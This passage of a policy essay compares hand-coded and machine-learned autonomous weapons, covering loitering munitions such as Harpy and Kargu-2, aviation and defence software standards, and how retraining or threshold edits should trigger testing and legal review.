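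### How far the laboratory results carry

Many experiments probably exaggerate automation bias because they use members of the public who have no stake in the result. People who earn a few dollars for an online survey, for example, have little incentive to check the machine's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks that matched their work. Where studies did find bias among experts doing their real tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

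Other features of the experiments probably make automation bias look too small. Horowitz and Kahn's adviser was wrong about half the time, and an army would hardly field a weapon that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiments are also short. The cadets finished in about 12 minutes, whereas a Patriot crew may watch a quiet screen for most of a day. Nobody knows whether these effects cancel out the ones that make the bias look too large.

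### What a duty to explain could improve

The evidence that explanations help an operator decide within seconds is weak, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's results suggest that detailed ones can do harm. An explanation that makes operators more suspicious also leads them to block more correct shots. Suppose a battery proposes 10,000 shots, 10 of them wrong. A new display raises the share of wrong shots that operators stop from 50 to 70 per cent, and of right shots from 1 to 2 per cent. The operators prevent two more mistaken shots but block about 100 more shots at real threats. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the battery is guarding a wartime airfield or one next to a busy civilian air route.

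There is a stronger case for explaining the system to crews and commanders beforehand. Pharmer and colleagues found that fairly simple instructions helped, and a crew that knows about dead transponders can watch for them. This applies to both rule-based and machine-learning systems. A briefing on a trained classifier's known failures doesn't require anyone to understand its parameters, but the developers must have looked for those failures.

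Accident investigations provide more evidence that explanations help establish accountability afterwards than laboratory experiments do, since the experiments have mostly studied decisions. Auditors could explain the Dhahran failure because they could examine the code. For a neural network, a duty to keep the model, its training data and the recorded inputs would probably help investigators more than a duty to display an explanation during the engagement. A displayed explanation could even make accountability worse if an inquiry blamed the operator for failing to act on a screen of details that nobody could have read in ten seconds.

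A requirement that a weapon be "explainable by relevant personnel" does not settle any of these questions. A more useful requirement would have developers brief crews and commanders on known failures, test operator displays with real crews, and keep everything an investigator would need to rerun an engagement. It would also apply to the airfield's hand-written rule, and the battery's printout of three satisfied conditions would not be enough to meet it.

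## What the use of loitering munitions shows

Loitering munitions allow a closer comparison of hand-coded and trained weapons than air defence systems do, because several do much the same job by different means. Harpy compares radar emissions with a stored library and dives on a transmitter that matches. Other munitions carry cameras, and some of these use software trained to recognise vehicles or people.

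The comparison gives reason to doubt that people keep closer control of hand-coded weapons. The original Harpy does not show its users what it is about to hit, whereas most makers of camera-guided munitions say that a person approves every strike.

### Harpy, Switchblade 600 and V2U

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars whose positions the attacker knows only roughly. In the sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". The company also claims more than 40 years of field experience, which would put Harpy in service by 1985, when IAI was probably still developing it.

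How air forces use Harpy is less clear. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, could not verify when users let it choose among radars and when they pick the target themselves. Users have been able to pick the target since IAI developed a version with a datalink in the early 2000s.

The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, attacks tanks and other armoured vehicles. According to the company, an operator designates a target and the software follows it even if it moves. Following a target this way may not require a trained model. A tracker can store the part of the image that the operator selected, find the most similar part of the next frame and steer towards it. Engineers have written such trackers by hand for decades. Bode and Watts list the Switchblade 600 among eight munitions that apparently have some form of target recognition, but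 they found references to AI for only two munitions, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

Tracking and recognition differ when a tank drives behind a tree. The tracker may start following the tree instead. A trained recogniser can detect a tank that comes out on the other side, though it may not be the same tank.

Most public information about Russia's V2U drone comes from Russia's enemy, Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the drone contained a camera and a small Nvidia computer powerful enough to run a trained image recogniser, and concluded that it could search for and select targets by itself. The hardware makes this possible but doesn't prove it, because the computer could be there to compare the ground below with stored pictures for navigation, which Ukrainian intelligence thinks the V2U also does.

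### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, became famous because of one paragraph in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written by a UN panel that monitored the arms embargo. The paragraph describes how forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, drove back General Khalifa Haftar's troops in 2020. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked convoys and retreating troops, as had other loitering munitions. It added that these systems had been programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator.

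Journalists treated this as the possible start of a new era. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) is a typical headline, although the article noted that it wasn't clear whether any soldiers had died. The panel's wording supports a weaker claim than the headlines made. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone carried out any particular attack, and a weapon programmed to attack without a link may not have been used that way.

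The evidence of deaths is also weaker than it looks. A news account in the ICRC's online casebook reports that the drones caused "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but the sentence about casualties in the panel's text refers to his Pantsir air defence systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, concluded that the panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

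The panel gave a single list of sources for its whole account of the fighting: confidential military sources, UN reporting, papers by research institutes, social media and its own analysis. So outsiders can't tell who supplied the claim about programming, or whether that person had seen the software.

STM denied the story, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Its chief executive said that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed a button. But STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning, and it dropped the word "autonomous" from its descriptions of the drone after the panel's report. Bode and Watts think that STM changed only the wording, not the drone. They are probably right, but STM also claimed less in some of its old advertising than it seemed to. A 2018 video offered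 an autonomous attack "through entry of the target coordinates", and a drone can fly to coordinates that someone has typed in without any recognition.

The Kargu-2 could probably attack without a link in 2020. Nobody has shown publicly that it did so in Libya.

The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side in breach of the embargo. This attracted almost no attention, although IAI openly advertises Harpy as autonomous. IAI can use that word because Harpy attacks radars, while STM has reason to avoid it for a drone that can attack people. Makers' descriptions seem to depend at least as much on what buyers and the public will accept as on how the software works.

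### A Harpy mission, step by step

Suppose an enemy sends a Harpy against the radar of the invented airfield battery. The numbers here are also invented because the details of real libraries are secret.

Before launch, a planner chooses the area to search and loads a library whose one entry matches any radar that transmits between 2.8 and 3.1 gigahertz and sends 900 to 1,100 pulses a second. The planner therefore knows exactly what will trigger an attack. Civilian air traffic radars often transmit between 2.7 and 2.9 gigahertz at about 1,000 pulses a second, so some of them match. The planner can discover this from a list of nearby airports, then narrow the entry or move the search area before launch. But a narrower entry may miss the battery's radar if its crew changes frequency.

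On the way to its search area, Harpy follows a preset route or satellite navigation, so the planner knows where it should be. Someone may be able to redirect it, but only if it has a datalink. If jamming distorts the satellite signal, Harpy may search the wrong area, where the planner's check of local airports doesn't apply.

The search can last for hours. During that time the planner knows the area and the library, but not which radars are switched on. If the battery's crew moves the radar five kilometres within the area, Harpy can find it as soon as it transmits again. The attack doesn't depend on the link, so it can continue if the link fails.

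When an emission matches, Harpy homes in on it. In the original version, no person checks the match. According to Bode and Watts, Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling if the radar stops transmitting. The person best placed to stop the attack is therefore whoever can turn off the radar at the target. A military crew may know to do this, but a civilian air traffic controller almost certainly doesn't. The radio receiver also can't detect an ambulance parked beside the antenna.

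Radar crews have to weigh this danger against the need to detect aircraft. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old An-2 biplanes without pilots as bait to get Armenian crews to reveal their radars. Analysts suspect that Azerbaijan then struck the radars with Harop, a relative of Harpy that also carries a camera.

### A mission with trained recognition

Suppose an army sends a camera drone to find tanks in a wood beyond a village. Developers trained the drone's classifier on pictures of vehicles, and it no longer learns.

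Before launch, the planner sets the area, the class "tank" and a minimum score of 0.9. The planner knows the name of the class and perhaps the test results, but not exactly which objects the system will classify as tanks. An excavator with its arm lowered might score 0.6 from one side and 0.93 from another. The planner can use a list of airports to identify civilian radars, but could not predict these scores from a list of local vehicles.

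During the flight and the search, the operator sees video as long as the link works. The software draws a box around a vehicle and labels it, and the operator can reject the label, for example on seeing that a "tank" is an excavator. At this point the operator knows far more than Harpy's planner ever does. If a real tank drives away, the operator can follow it or give up.

A setting determines what the drone does when jamming cuts its link to the operator. It could abandon the attack, finish an attack on a vehicle the operator has already chosen, or look for a tank by itself. The camera, computer and classifier are the same in all three cases. Although the weapon uses machine learning, the most important control over it is therefore an ordinary hand-written rule for what to do if the link fails.

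If the drone abandons the attack, a moving tank escapes and the excavator is safe. If it finishes an attack the operator chose, it still acts on the operator's judgement, but that judgement may be out of date by the time it strikes. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target and flies at 30 metres per second takes about 17 seconds to arrive. Nobody can stop it in that time, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank. If the drone is searching by itself, the excavator may be the first thing it attacks.

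Adding a camera to a weapon can increase human control and also widen the range of things it can attack. IAI's newer Mini Harpy combines Harpy's radio seeker with a camera. According to the brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025), it can automatically search for and engage moving and stationary targets "of all types". Janes reported that IAI has also said operators can stop an attack at any stage. Both can be true of the same weapon, depending on its settings and whether its link to the operator works.

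### What 24 munitions have in common

Bode and Watts studied 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired, and published the entries in a separate *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023). They preferred makers' brochures and defence ministries' statements, and filled gaps with news reports, other catalogues and social media. They list three of the munitions as mainly attacking radars, nine armour, and twelve soldiers and light vehicles. They also examined how armies used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

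All 24 loitering munitions appear to have some automated navigation. Most makers advertise that a human approves each strike, and most of the munitions reportedly let operators call off an attack. Bode and Watts nevertheless conclude that many of these weapons have a latent ability to find and strike targets without approval, which could make human control "more nominal than meaningful".

Their argument about unpredictability doesn't depend on machine learning. People often launch a loitering munition without knowing when or where it will strike, and this uncertainty grows with its search area and flight time. Makers have begun launching small munitions from other aircraft, which extends the munitions' reach. By this argument, Harpy should worry people more than a short-range drone with a classifier.

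Supporters of loitering munitions reply that extra time in the air gives soldiers longer to decide what to strike. Half an hour of circling does help an operator who has a clear picture of the scene and a working link to the munition. Without these, it only gives the scene more time to change.

Bode and Watts's catalogue of loitering munitions, like their catalogue of air defence systems, is better evidence of what makers offer than of what soldiers do. They quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who observes that the advertised autonomy often means steering towards a target that a person has identified. So the eight munitions they count as having target recognition don't necessarily choose their own targets.

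They recommend banning machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions. This recommendation goes beyond their evidence, since they found references to AI in only two of the 24 munitions. The ban would also not cover Harpy, the clearest case in the catalogue of a weapon that can attack without human approval. Their other recommendations, such as limits on duration and area and direct human assessment of each target, would cover Harpy.

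### Trained guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has been the main reason to add machine-learned guidance to small drones. A pilot often loses the video link just before impact, when the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and the software completes the attack.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of such attacks from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs five to ten drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it, which explains why both sides want it.

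The figure is credible as a rough estimate, but it appears to come from people involved in the work, not from a controlled trial. It also measures military success, not whether attacks avoid civilians. If a pilot mistakes a farmer's truck for an army truck and the software hits it, the attack counts as a success. The 20 to 30 per cent of attacks that fail could include both crashes in empty fields and hits on the wrong vehicle, which matter very differently to the people nearby.

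Neither Russia nor Ukraine seems to have published figures in 2025 or 2026 on how often drones with trained guidance strike something other than the chosen target. Both publish videos of hits, as Azerbaijan did in 2020, when it showed its strikes on big screens in Baku. Such videos prove that some attacks worked, but armies have little reason to release the ones in which a drone hit a tree or a civilian car.

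Drones can also resist jamming without trained guidance. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't disrupt, so the pilot can watch the target until impact and can still turn the drone away in the last 17 seconds. The cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

### Do limits on time, area and target work equally well?

One view is that if a commander limits where a weapon searches, for how long and for what, it doesn't matter whether engineers wrote the target profile or trained it. The table uses figures that Bode and Watts collected to show how much these limits must restrain.

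| Munition | Endurance | Range | What can find the target | Operator's role, according to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 9 hours | 200 km (communication range) | Radio receiver and emission library | None needed after launch |
| Harop | 9 hours | 200 km | Camera and radio receiver | Selects the target on video |
| Warmate | 1 hour | 30 km | Camera | Assesses the target before the strike |
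| Kargu-2 | 30 minutes | 10 km | Camera with recognition software | Carries out the strike |

A circle with a radius of 200 kilometres has 400 times the area of one with a radius of 10 kilometres. Limits on area and duration therefore matter more for the old hand-coded weapon than for the small drone.

How well they work depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a munition attacks the first object that matches. It encounters $T$ real targets and $C$ civilian objects in random order, and matches a share $p$ of the targets and a share $q$ of the civilian objects. The chance that it attacks a civilian object is roughly

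$$\frac{qC}{qC+pT}.$$

A trained recogniser might search an area with 5 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, about 10 per cent of its attacks hit civilian vehicles. If it mistakes one in 100, the share is about 53 per cent.

Cutting the area to a quarter changes neither share if tanks and civilian vehicles are evenly mixed, because $C$ and $T$ shrink in proportion. Choosing an area with fewer civilian vehicles per tank lowers both shares. In a wood with the same 5 tanks and only 10 civilian vehicles, they fall to 0.2 and 2 per cent. A duty to limit the area should therefore require commanders to know what is inside it, however small the area.

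The same formula can make Harpy look worse. If two matching civilian radars transmit all day and one military radar transmits half the time, about 80 per cent of attacks hit a civilian radar. But a planner can check the library against each known civilian radar and see that both match. If neither matched, the risk from them would be zero. For the trained recogniser, $q$ is an estimate from test pictures, and distribution shift can make the true value much higher in a new place.

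The appropriate time limit also depends on the target. New civilian radars rarely appear within a day, but on a road that carries 60 civilian vehicles an hour, 30 pass a drone in half an hour and 540 in nine hours. A limit that is sensible for hunting radars may therefore be far too long for hunting trucks.

So limits on use can protect civilians from both kinds of weapon, but not equally well. A planner can work out fairly precisely how much they reduce the risk from Harpy, but for a trained recogniser the benefit depends on an error rate that may not have been measured in the place where the weapon is used.

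### When the target class is uncertain

The opposing view is that trained recognition of people and vehicles needs further limits because the target class itself is uncertain. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warns that more complex target recognition has made it harder for users to understand what might trigger an attack. This fairly describes the planner who can't predict which excavators will score above 0.9.

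But uncertainty about whether a vehicle belongs to an army does not come from training. The UN panel on Libya recorded that a ship delivered more than 500 civilian four-wheel-drive vehicles to Benghazi in January 2020, for Haftar's forces to fit with weapons. Any of them could look like a farmer's truck until someone mounted a gun on it. STM's 2018 video appears to show the Kargu-2 detecting and striking a parked pick-up truck. A trained recogniser or a hand-written template for the shape of a pick-up could identify every pick-up in Libya correctly without showing which ones belonged to an army.

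Lawful targets are even harder to identify when they are people. STM's chief executive said that the company's software could differentiate between humans, animals and vehicles, but the class "human" includes every civilian in the war. A retreating soldier is normally a lawful target, while a surrendering soldier is not, and raised hands may be the only visible difference between them. A person watching the video might also miss this, but understands what to look for.

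The case for extra limits is therefore strong, but most should depend on the target rather than the technique. Bode and Watts, like the Red Cross, would prohibit autonomous attacks on people and restrict other autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature. Neither a template matcher nor a neural network could then be used to attack pick-up trucks, but both could still be used against air defence radars.

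Training does matter in one respect, the range of targets a weapon can recognise. Engineers could write rules for recognising a radar emission, but nobody has managed to write reliable ones for recognising a person or a truck from every angle. Trained recognition makes it practical to send a weapon after these targets without a person watching. An army should therefore have to test a trained recogniser on the region's civilian traffic before letting it search alone. When a person has just chosen the vehicle and the software only guides the weapon to it, the software needs a lighter version of this test, mainly to measure how often it switches to something else.

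### Software that changes overnight

Even good evidence about these weapons can go out of date quickly. A technician can load a new classifier into a drone between flights without changing the drone's appearance. Ukrainian intelligence's findings from a V2U in 2025 may not apply to one launched in 2026. Investigators can identify a drone's computer from the wreckage, but the software may be encrypted or destroyed, and they couldn't learn much from a recovered network's parameters alone.

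The behavior of hand-coded weapons can change just as invisibly. If a planner widens one frequency range in Harpy's library, the next Harpy may attack a kind of radar that the last one ignored. This change would be easier to understand than one made by retraining a network, but only for someone who had both versions of the library.

The rule for what the drone does when it loses its link may be the easiest thing to change. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes loitering munitions as usually operating with human approval but apparently able to use force without it. In the invented tank mission, these two cases differ by one setting. Inspectors could confirm that the drone abandons its attack when the link fails, and a technician could set it to keep searching by the next day.

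Armies could record the software version, the target library and the lost-link setting for every launch. Since the munition destroys itself, the unit that launched it could keep the record. The UN panel could have used such a record from Libya to check whether anyone had set a Kargu-2 to attack without a link.

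## How engineering standards and weapon reviews treat the two kinds

The people who approve aircraft and weapons have had to decide whether rules written for ordinary software also work for trained models. Their choices are useful evidence of whether norms for one kind of system fit the other. If they wrote separate rules for trained models, they probably thought that the old ones did not transfer, and if they also left hand-written code under the old rules, they probably thought that it did not need the new ones.

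### What civil aviation decided

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which regulators in the United States and Europe accept. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, level C covers failures that might injure people but would probably not kill them, and level E covers failures with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers must supply more evidence that the code does what the written requirements specify and nothing else.

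This method depends on tracing requirements to code, and it is impossible to trace them to the individual parameters of a trained model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, which can subtly change its outputs.

Since 2019, a joint committee of the engineering society SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has been writing a separate standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It is still a draft. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), list a target date of June 2026 and about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The committee's web page, *WG-114* (EUROCAE), now lists 31 December 2026 as the target.

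The draft mainly adds requirements for data. Developers have to set quality criteria for their data, document how they collected and prepared it, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing. Regulators also want them to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions the model is meant to handle. The aim is "learning assurance", evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs.

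For the invented airfield classifier, the domain might include aircraft with both working and failed transponders. The developers would then look for recorded flights of both sorts and find that almost none of their friendly aircraft had a failed transponder. But if nobody thinks to list transponder failure, the domain has the same gap as the hand-written rule.

The draft standard keeps most existing practice. Engineers draw a boundary around the machine-learning model and the data processing it needs, and apply the draft standard inside that boundary. Ordinary software stays under DO-178C, and the safety assessment of the whole system stays largely the same.

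The first edition will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise doesn't initially accept machine learning at levels A or B. If an air force applied these levels to the airfield battery, the risk of shooting down a friendly jet would surely put the battery at level A. The hand-written rule could still be approved if the safety assessment had also overlooked dead transponders, but there would be no agreed way to approve the classifier. Assessors trust the two kinds of system differently, but their limit reflects how good they think the evidence is, not which battery would kill fewer pilots.

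The committee was not entirely neutral. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's published list of concerns, aims to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used", which assumes that they can't. The experience of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is better evidence because the agency prefers to keep existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate. Collins Aerospace asked it to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a job that a conventional but computationally demanding algorithm could do. Although the pilot still makes the decision and the software is only level D, the FAA and Collins had to agree on new forms of evidence about the training data and the network's performance.

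Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA thinks the draft standard pays too much attention to how developers work and too little to the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This objection is stronger for weapons, since an army may buy a model from a supplier who won't reveal the training data.

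### When European guidance reaches written rules

EASA's guidance at first covered only machine learning. In *Concept Paper*, the agency's March 2024 guidance, Soudain explains that already certified rule-based algorithms "are not the target". The paper also describes machine learning models as harder to verify than rule-based software.

EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue that also covers symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from knowledge that people have encoded. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal, the agency distinguishes such systems from traditional programs, where people wrote every rule into the code and can trace each one. This distinction resembles the AI Act's doubtful line between inference and execution, so the way an engineer arranged the code might again determine whether the airfield's rule needs the new guidance.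 Still, the proposal is evidence that some systems built from human knowledge also need more than the old software rules.

None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA's first specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, are also only a proposal (EASA, 2026).

### Defence guidance covers more hand-coded systems

Department of Defense guidance covers much more hand-coded software. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies to military systems that act independently in the physical world, whether their AI comes from machine learning or from "complex programming rules". That should include Patriot, which has millions of lines of code. The guidebook excludes automatic systems without complex rules, such as landmines.

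The airfield battery probably falls outside the guidebook's scope too, because its rule has only three conditions. Complexity is a reasonable guide to how hard a system is to test, but a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The exclusion is unfortunate because the battery's rule has the first problem listed in the guidebook's summary, which is that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable.

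A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, show further guides for software, cyber security and simulation. The test team for a hybrid weapon may need all of them.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which checks whether a system works under realistic conditions. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and defines autonomous systems by their authority to make decisions without human intervention. A hand-coded weapon can meet that definition. But the manual contrasts AI-enabled systems with conventional ones whose logic people code by hand, and most of its detailed requirements concern training data and trained models. Testers of a hand-coded weapon would have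 to work out for themselves which requirements apply.

One of those duties, keeping independent test data, ought to apply to both kinds. Testers must keep a set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. The equivalent for a rule-based weapon would be a set of scenarios that the people who wrote the rule have not seen.

Britain's counterpart is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its scope depends on what counts as AI. The ministry's 2022 AI strategy used the term for technologies that let machines perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data. On that definition, hand-written software that classifies aircraft should be in scope, but an official could cite the word "especially" to argue otherwise.

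*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, lists ten ways to secure human control over military AI, from national regulation to the training of personnel. Only one, choosing suitable training data, applies only to trained models. This suggests that most of what Britain needs to do to control weapons that use machine learning would also help with hand-coded ones, though the paper isn't official policy.

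| Document | Status in December 2026 | Is hand-coded autonomy in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use since 2011 | Yes, for civil aircraft |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | No, hand-written parts stay under older standards |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published; Issue 3 proposed | Only if the system reasons from encoded knowledge, under Issue 3 |
| US guidebook for autonomous systems | Published in 2025 | Yes, if the rules are complex |
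| US operational test manual | In effect since December 2024 | Yes, but most detailed duties concern trained models |
| JSP 936 | Published in 2024 | Probably, if the software does work that normally needs human intelligence |

### Editing one threshold

Suppose the enemy buys a missile that flies at 230 metres per second, so an engineer lowers the battery's speed threshold from 250 to 220. If the number appears only in the firing rule, the engineer can state exactly which decisions will change. The new threshold affects only decisions about silent objects within 10 degrees of the line that fly faster than 220 but no faster than 250 metres per second.

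Testers should check speeds just above and below 220 metres per second and repeat the tests that show each condition works. They should also find out who else flies at these speeds. Before the edit, the battery would not fire at a friendly jet with a failed transponder flying at 240 metres per second, but now it will.

A small edit can also change decisions that seem unrelated to it. Suppose the program uses the same number to choose which aircraft to question by radio, and needs 0.05 seconds to process each reply. With 10 such aircraft, it finishes in half a second. Many airliners cruise at 220 to 250 metres per second, so the edit might raise the number of aircraft to 40 and the time to two seconds. If the battery waits only one second for replies, it may then shoot down a friendly jet flying at 280 metres per second with a working transponder, although the engineer did not intend to change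 how the program treats such aircraft.

Engineers look for the side effects of an edit with a change impact analysis, which traces everything that depends on the edited part, including memory and processing time. This is quick in a small, well-organized program, but in an old one, nobody may know all the places where a number is used, as the incomplete repair of the Patriot missile system's time conversion showed.

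### Retraining the classifier

Now suppose that the developers of the airfield classifier collect flights with dead transponders, add them to the training data and retrain. The old formula was $z = -4 + 3s - 0.1d - 7r - 0.5c$. The new one is

$$z = -5 + 3.2s - 0.1d - 5r - 4c,$$

where the letters stand for the same inputs as before: speed, degrees off the line, friendly reply and return corridor. The battery still fires when the score exceeds 0.9. The table compares the two versions, with the fighter and the missile both flying straight at the airfield outside the corridor.

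| Object | Old score | New score | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet in the corridor, dead transponder, 280 m/s, 4 degrees off the line | 0.97 | 0.39 | The battery now spares it |
| Friendly fighter, working transponder, 400 m/s | 0.73 | 0.94 | The battery now shoots it down |
| Enemy missile, no reply, 210 m/s | 0.91 | 0.85 | The battery now lets it through |

The repair worked but caused two new mistakes. The developers had added no data about fast fighters or slow missiles. The new data contained friendly aircraft that did not reply, so a reply became less useful for telling friends from enemies, and its weight fell from 7 to 5. The classifier uses that weight for every aircraft that replies, so the change also affected fighters whose transponders worked. A large network similarly shares its parameters between inputs.

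Testers have to treat a retrained model as a new one, repeat all the earlier tests, and add tests for the new data. They also need to test the exact version that will go into the weapon. The US test manual warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models, and that compressing a model or converting it for another computer may affect it.

An improvement in average accuracy isn't enough, because the new model may make mistakes the old one didn't. If the old model made 100 mistakes on 10,000 recorded flights and the new one makes 80, the new model may have corrected 60 mistakes and introduced 40. Testers can find those 40 with differential testing, running both versions on the same inputs and examining every disagreement. Differential testing is just as useful after someone edits a rule. It might have revealed the late replies if the test had included heavy traffic and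 realistic timing.

### Which changes need new approval

Once testers know what a change does, someone has to decide whether the weapon needs approval again. In the 2022 CSIS commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen asked whether every software update and retraining would send an autonomous weapon back through the Pentagon's senior review. He feared that this would make a difficult process impossible. Delaying an update can also be dangerous, since a model may perform worse as the battlefield changes.

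Allen proposed that the senior officials approve the process for making changes. They would assess how developers will produce new training data and how testers will check updates, and list the new features that require another review. The 2023 directive is compatible with this approach. It requires new approval after large enough changes to the algorithms but doesn't specify how large those changes must be.

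The proposal is sensible, but its value depends on the tests. If the approved process required only that average accuracy not fall, the model that shoots at friendly fighters could pass. The officials should name cases that must not get worse, such as aircraft that send a friendly reply. Testers should also replace their hidden test data from time to time, because developers who keep retraining until they pass the same test may fit the model to that test.

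Rule-based weapons need the same arrangement. Adding a new type of radar to Harpy's library changes what it attacks more than retraining a drone on sharper pictures of the same tanks does, so a policy that covered only retraining would not cover the bigger change.

### What a legal reviewer needs

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews weapons under its own policy.

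Reviewers ask the same legal questions about both kinds of system but need different evidence to answer them. For example, they ask whether soldiers can direct the weapon at military targets and limit its effects as the law requires.

For the airfield rule, a reviewer needs the three conditions in plain language, the assumptions behind them, the settings that operators can change, and test results for cases where an assumption fails. A lawyer who can't program can still read "no friendly reply" and ask what happens when a transponder breaks.

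A reviewer would not think to ask that question after reading the classifier's weights. The reviewer needs a description of its intended operating conditions, the sources of its training data, and its error rates for each type of aircraft and each region. The breakdown by aircraft type matters because one mistake in 1,000 flights could be unacceptable if all the mistakes involve airliners. A review of Patriot would need similar test results, even though people wrote its rules, because a lawyer can't read its code either.

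The treaty refers to new weapons, which raises Allen's question again in legal form. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. A strict reading could require a lawyer to examine every retrained model and every edited threshold. It would be more practical for the first review to set limits, such as permitted target types, places of use and maximum error rates, and require another review for any change that exceeds them. Boardman and McNeish also recommend reassessing a system when it becomes part of a larger one, which for the battery would include connecting it to somebody else's classifier.

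### Few known reviews and pressure to move faster

No completed American senior review of an autonomous weapon seems to be public. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one, and Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had tried to put a weapon through one. By early 2023 the Pentagon was telling campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that the defence secretary must now report to Congress annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The reports go to the defence committees, so the public may never see them.

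Without known reviews, outsiders can't compare how senior officials treat hand-coded and learned weapons. The lack of known reviews doesn't prove that the process is too strict, because some weapons are exempt, others are still experiments, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The Pentagon has cut testing staff and pressed for faster approvals. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that wrote the operational test manual to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. These changes may affect learned weapons more than rule-based ones, because building independent data sets and repeating tests after each retraining takes a lot of work.

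*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Drones over military bases are a real threat, and the memo still provides for legal reviews, but the article mentions no similar record for officials who approve a poorly tested weapon. The pressure to approve is the same whether the weapon uses written rules or a trained model.

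### One standard with additions, or two tracks

Separate tracks for weapons with hand-coded software and weapons that use machine learning would have some advantages. Specialists could revise the machine learning rules every year without reopening a software standard that works well. Makers of a gun with only hand-coded software would not have to read requirements on training data.

Most learned weapons are hybrids of written rules and trained models, which makes them difficult to review. In the airfield classifier, an engineer set the firing threshold at 0.9, but its effect depends on the model's scores. After the retraining, the slow enemy missile scores 0.85. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 0.84, the battery will shoot the missile down, but it will also fire at friendly fighters with working transponders from about 365 metres per second, instead of about 380. The software team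 might treat the new threshold as a trivial edit, and the machine learning team might not test it because the model hasn't changed.

Civil aviation's approach is better for systems that combine trained and hand-written parts. One safety assessment covers the whole system, and below it engineers apply the machine learning standard to the model and the software standard to everything else. This is effectively a common standard with additions, though it spans several documents. A weapons authority could do the same, as long as one person had to approve each interface between trained and hand-written parts.

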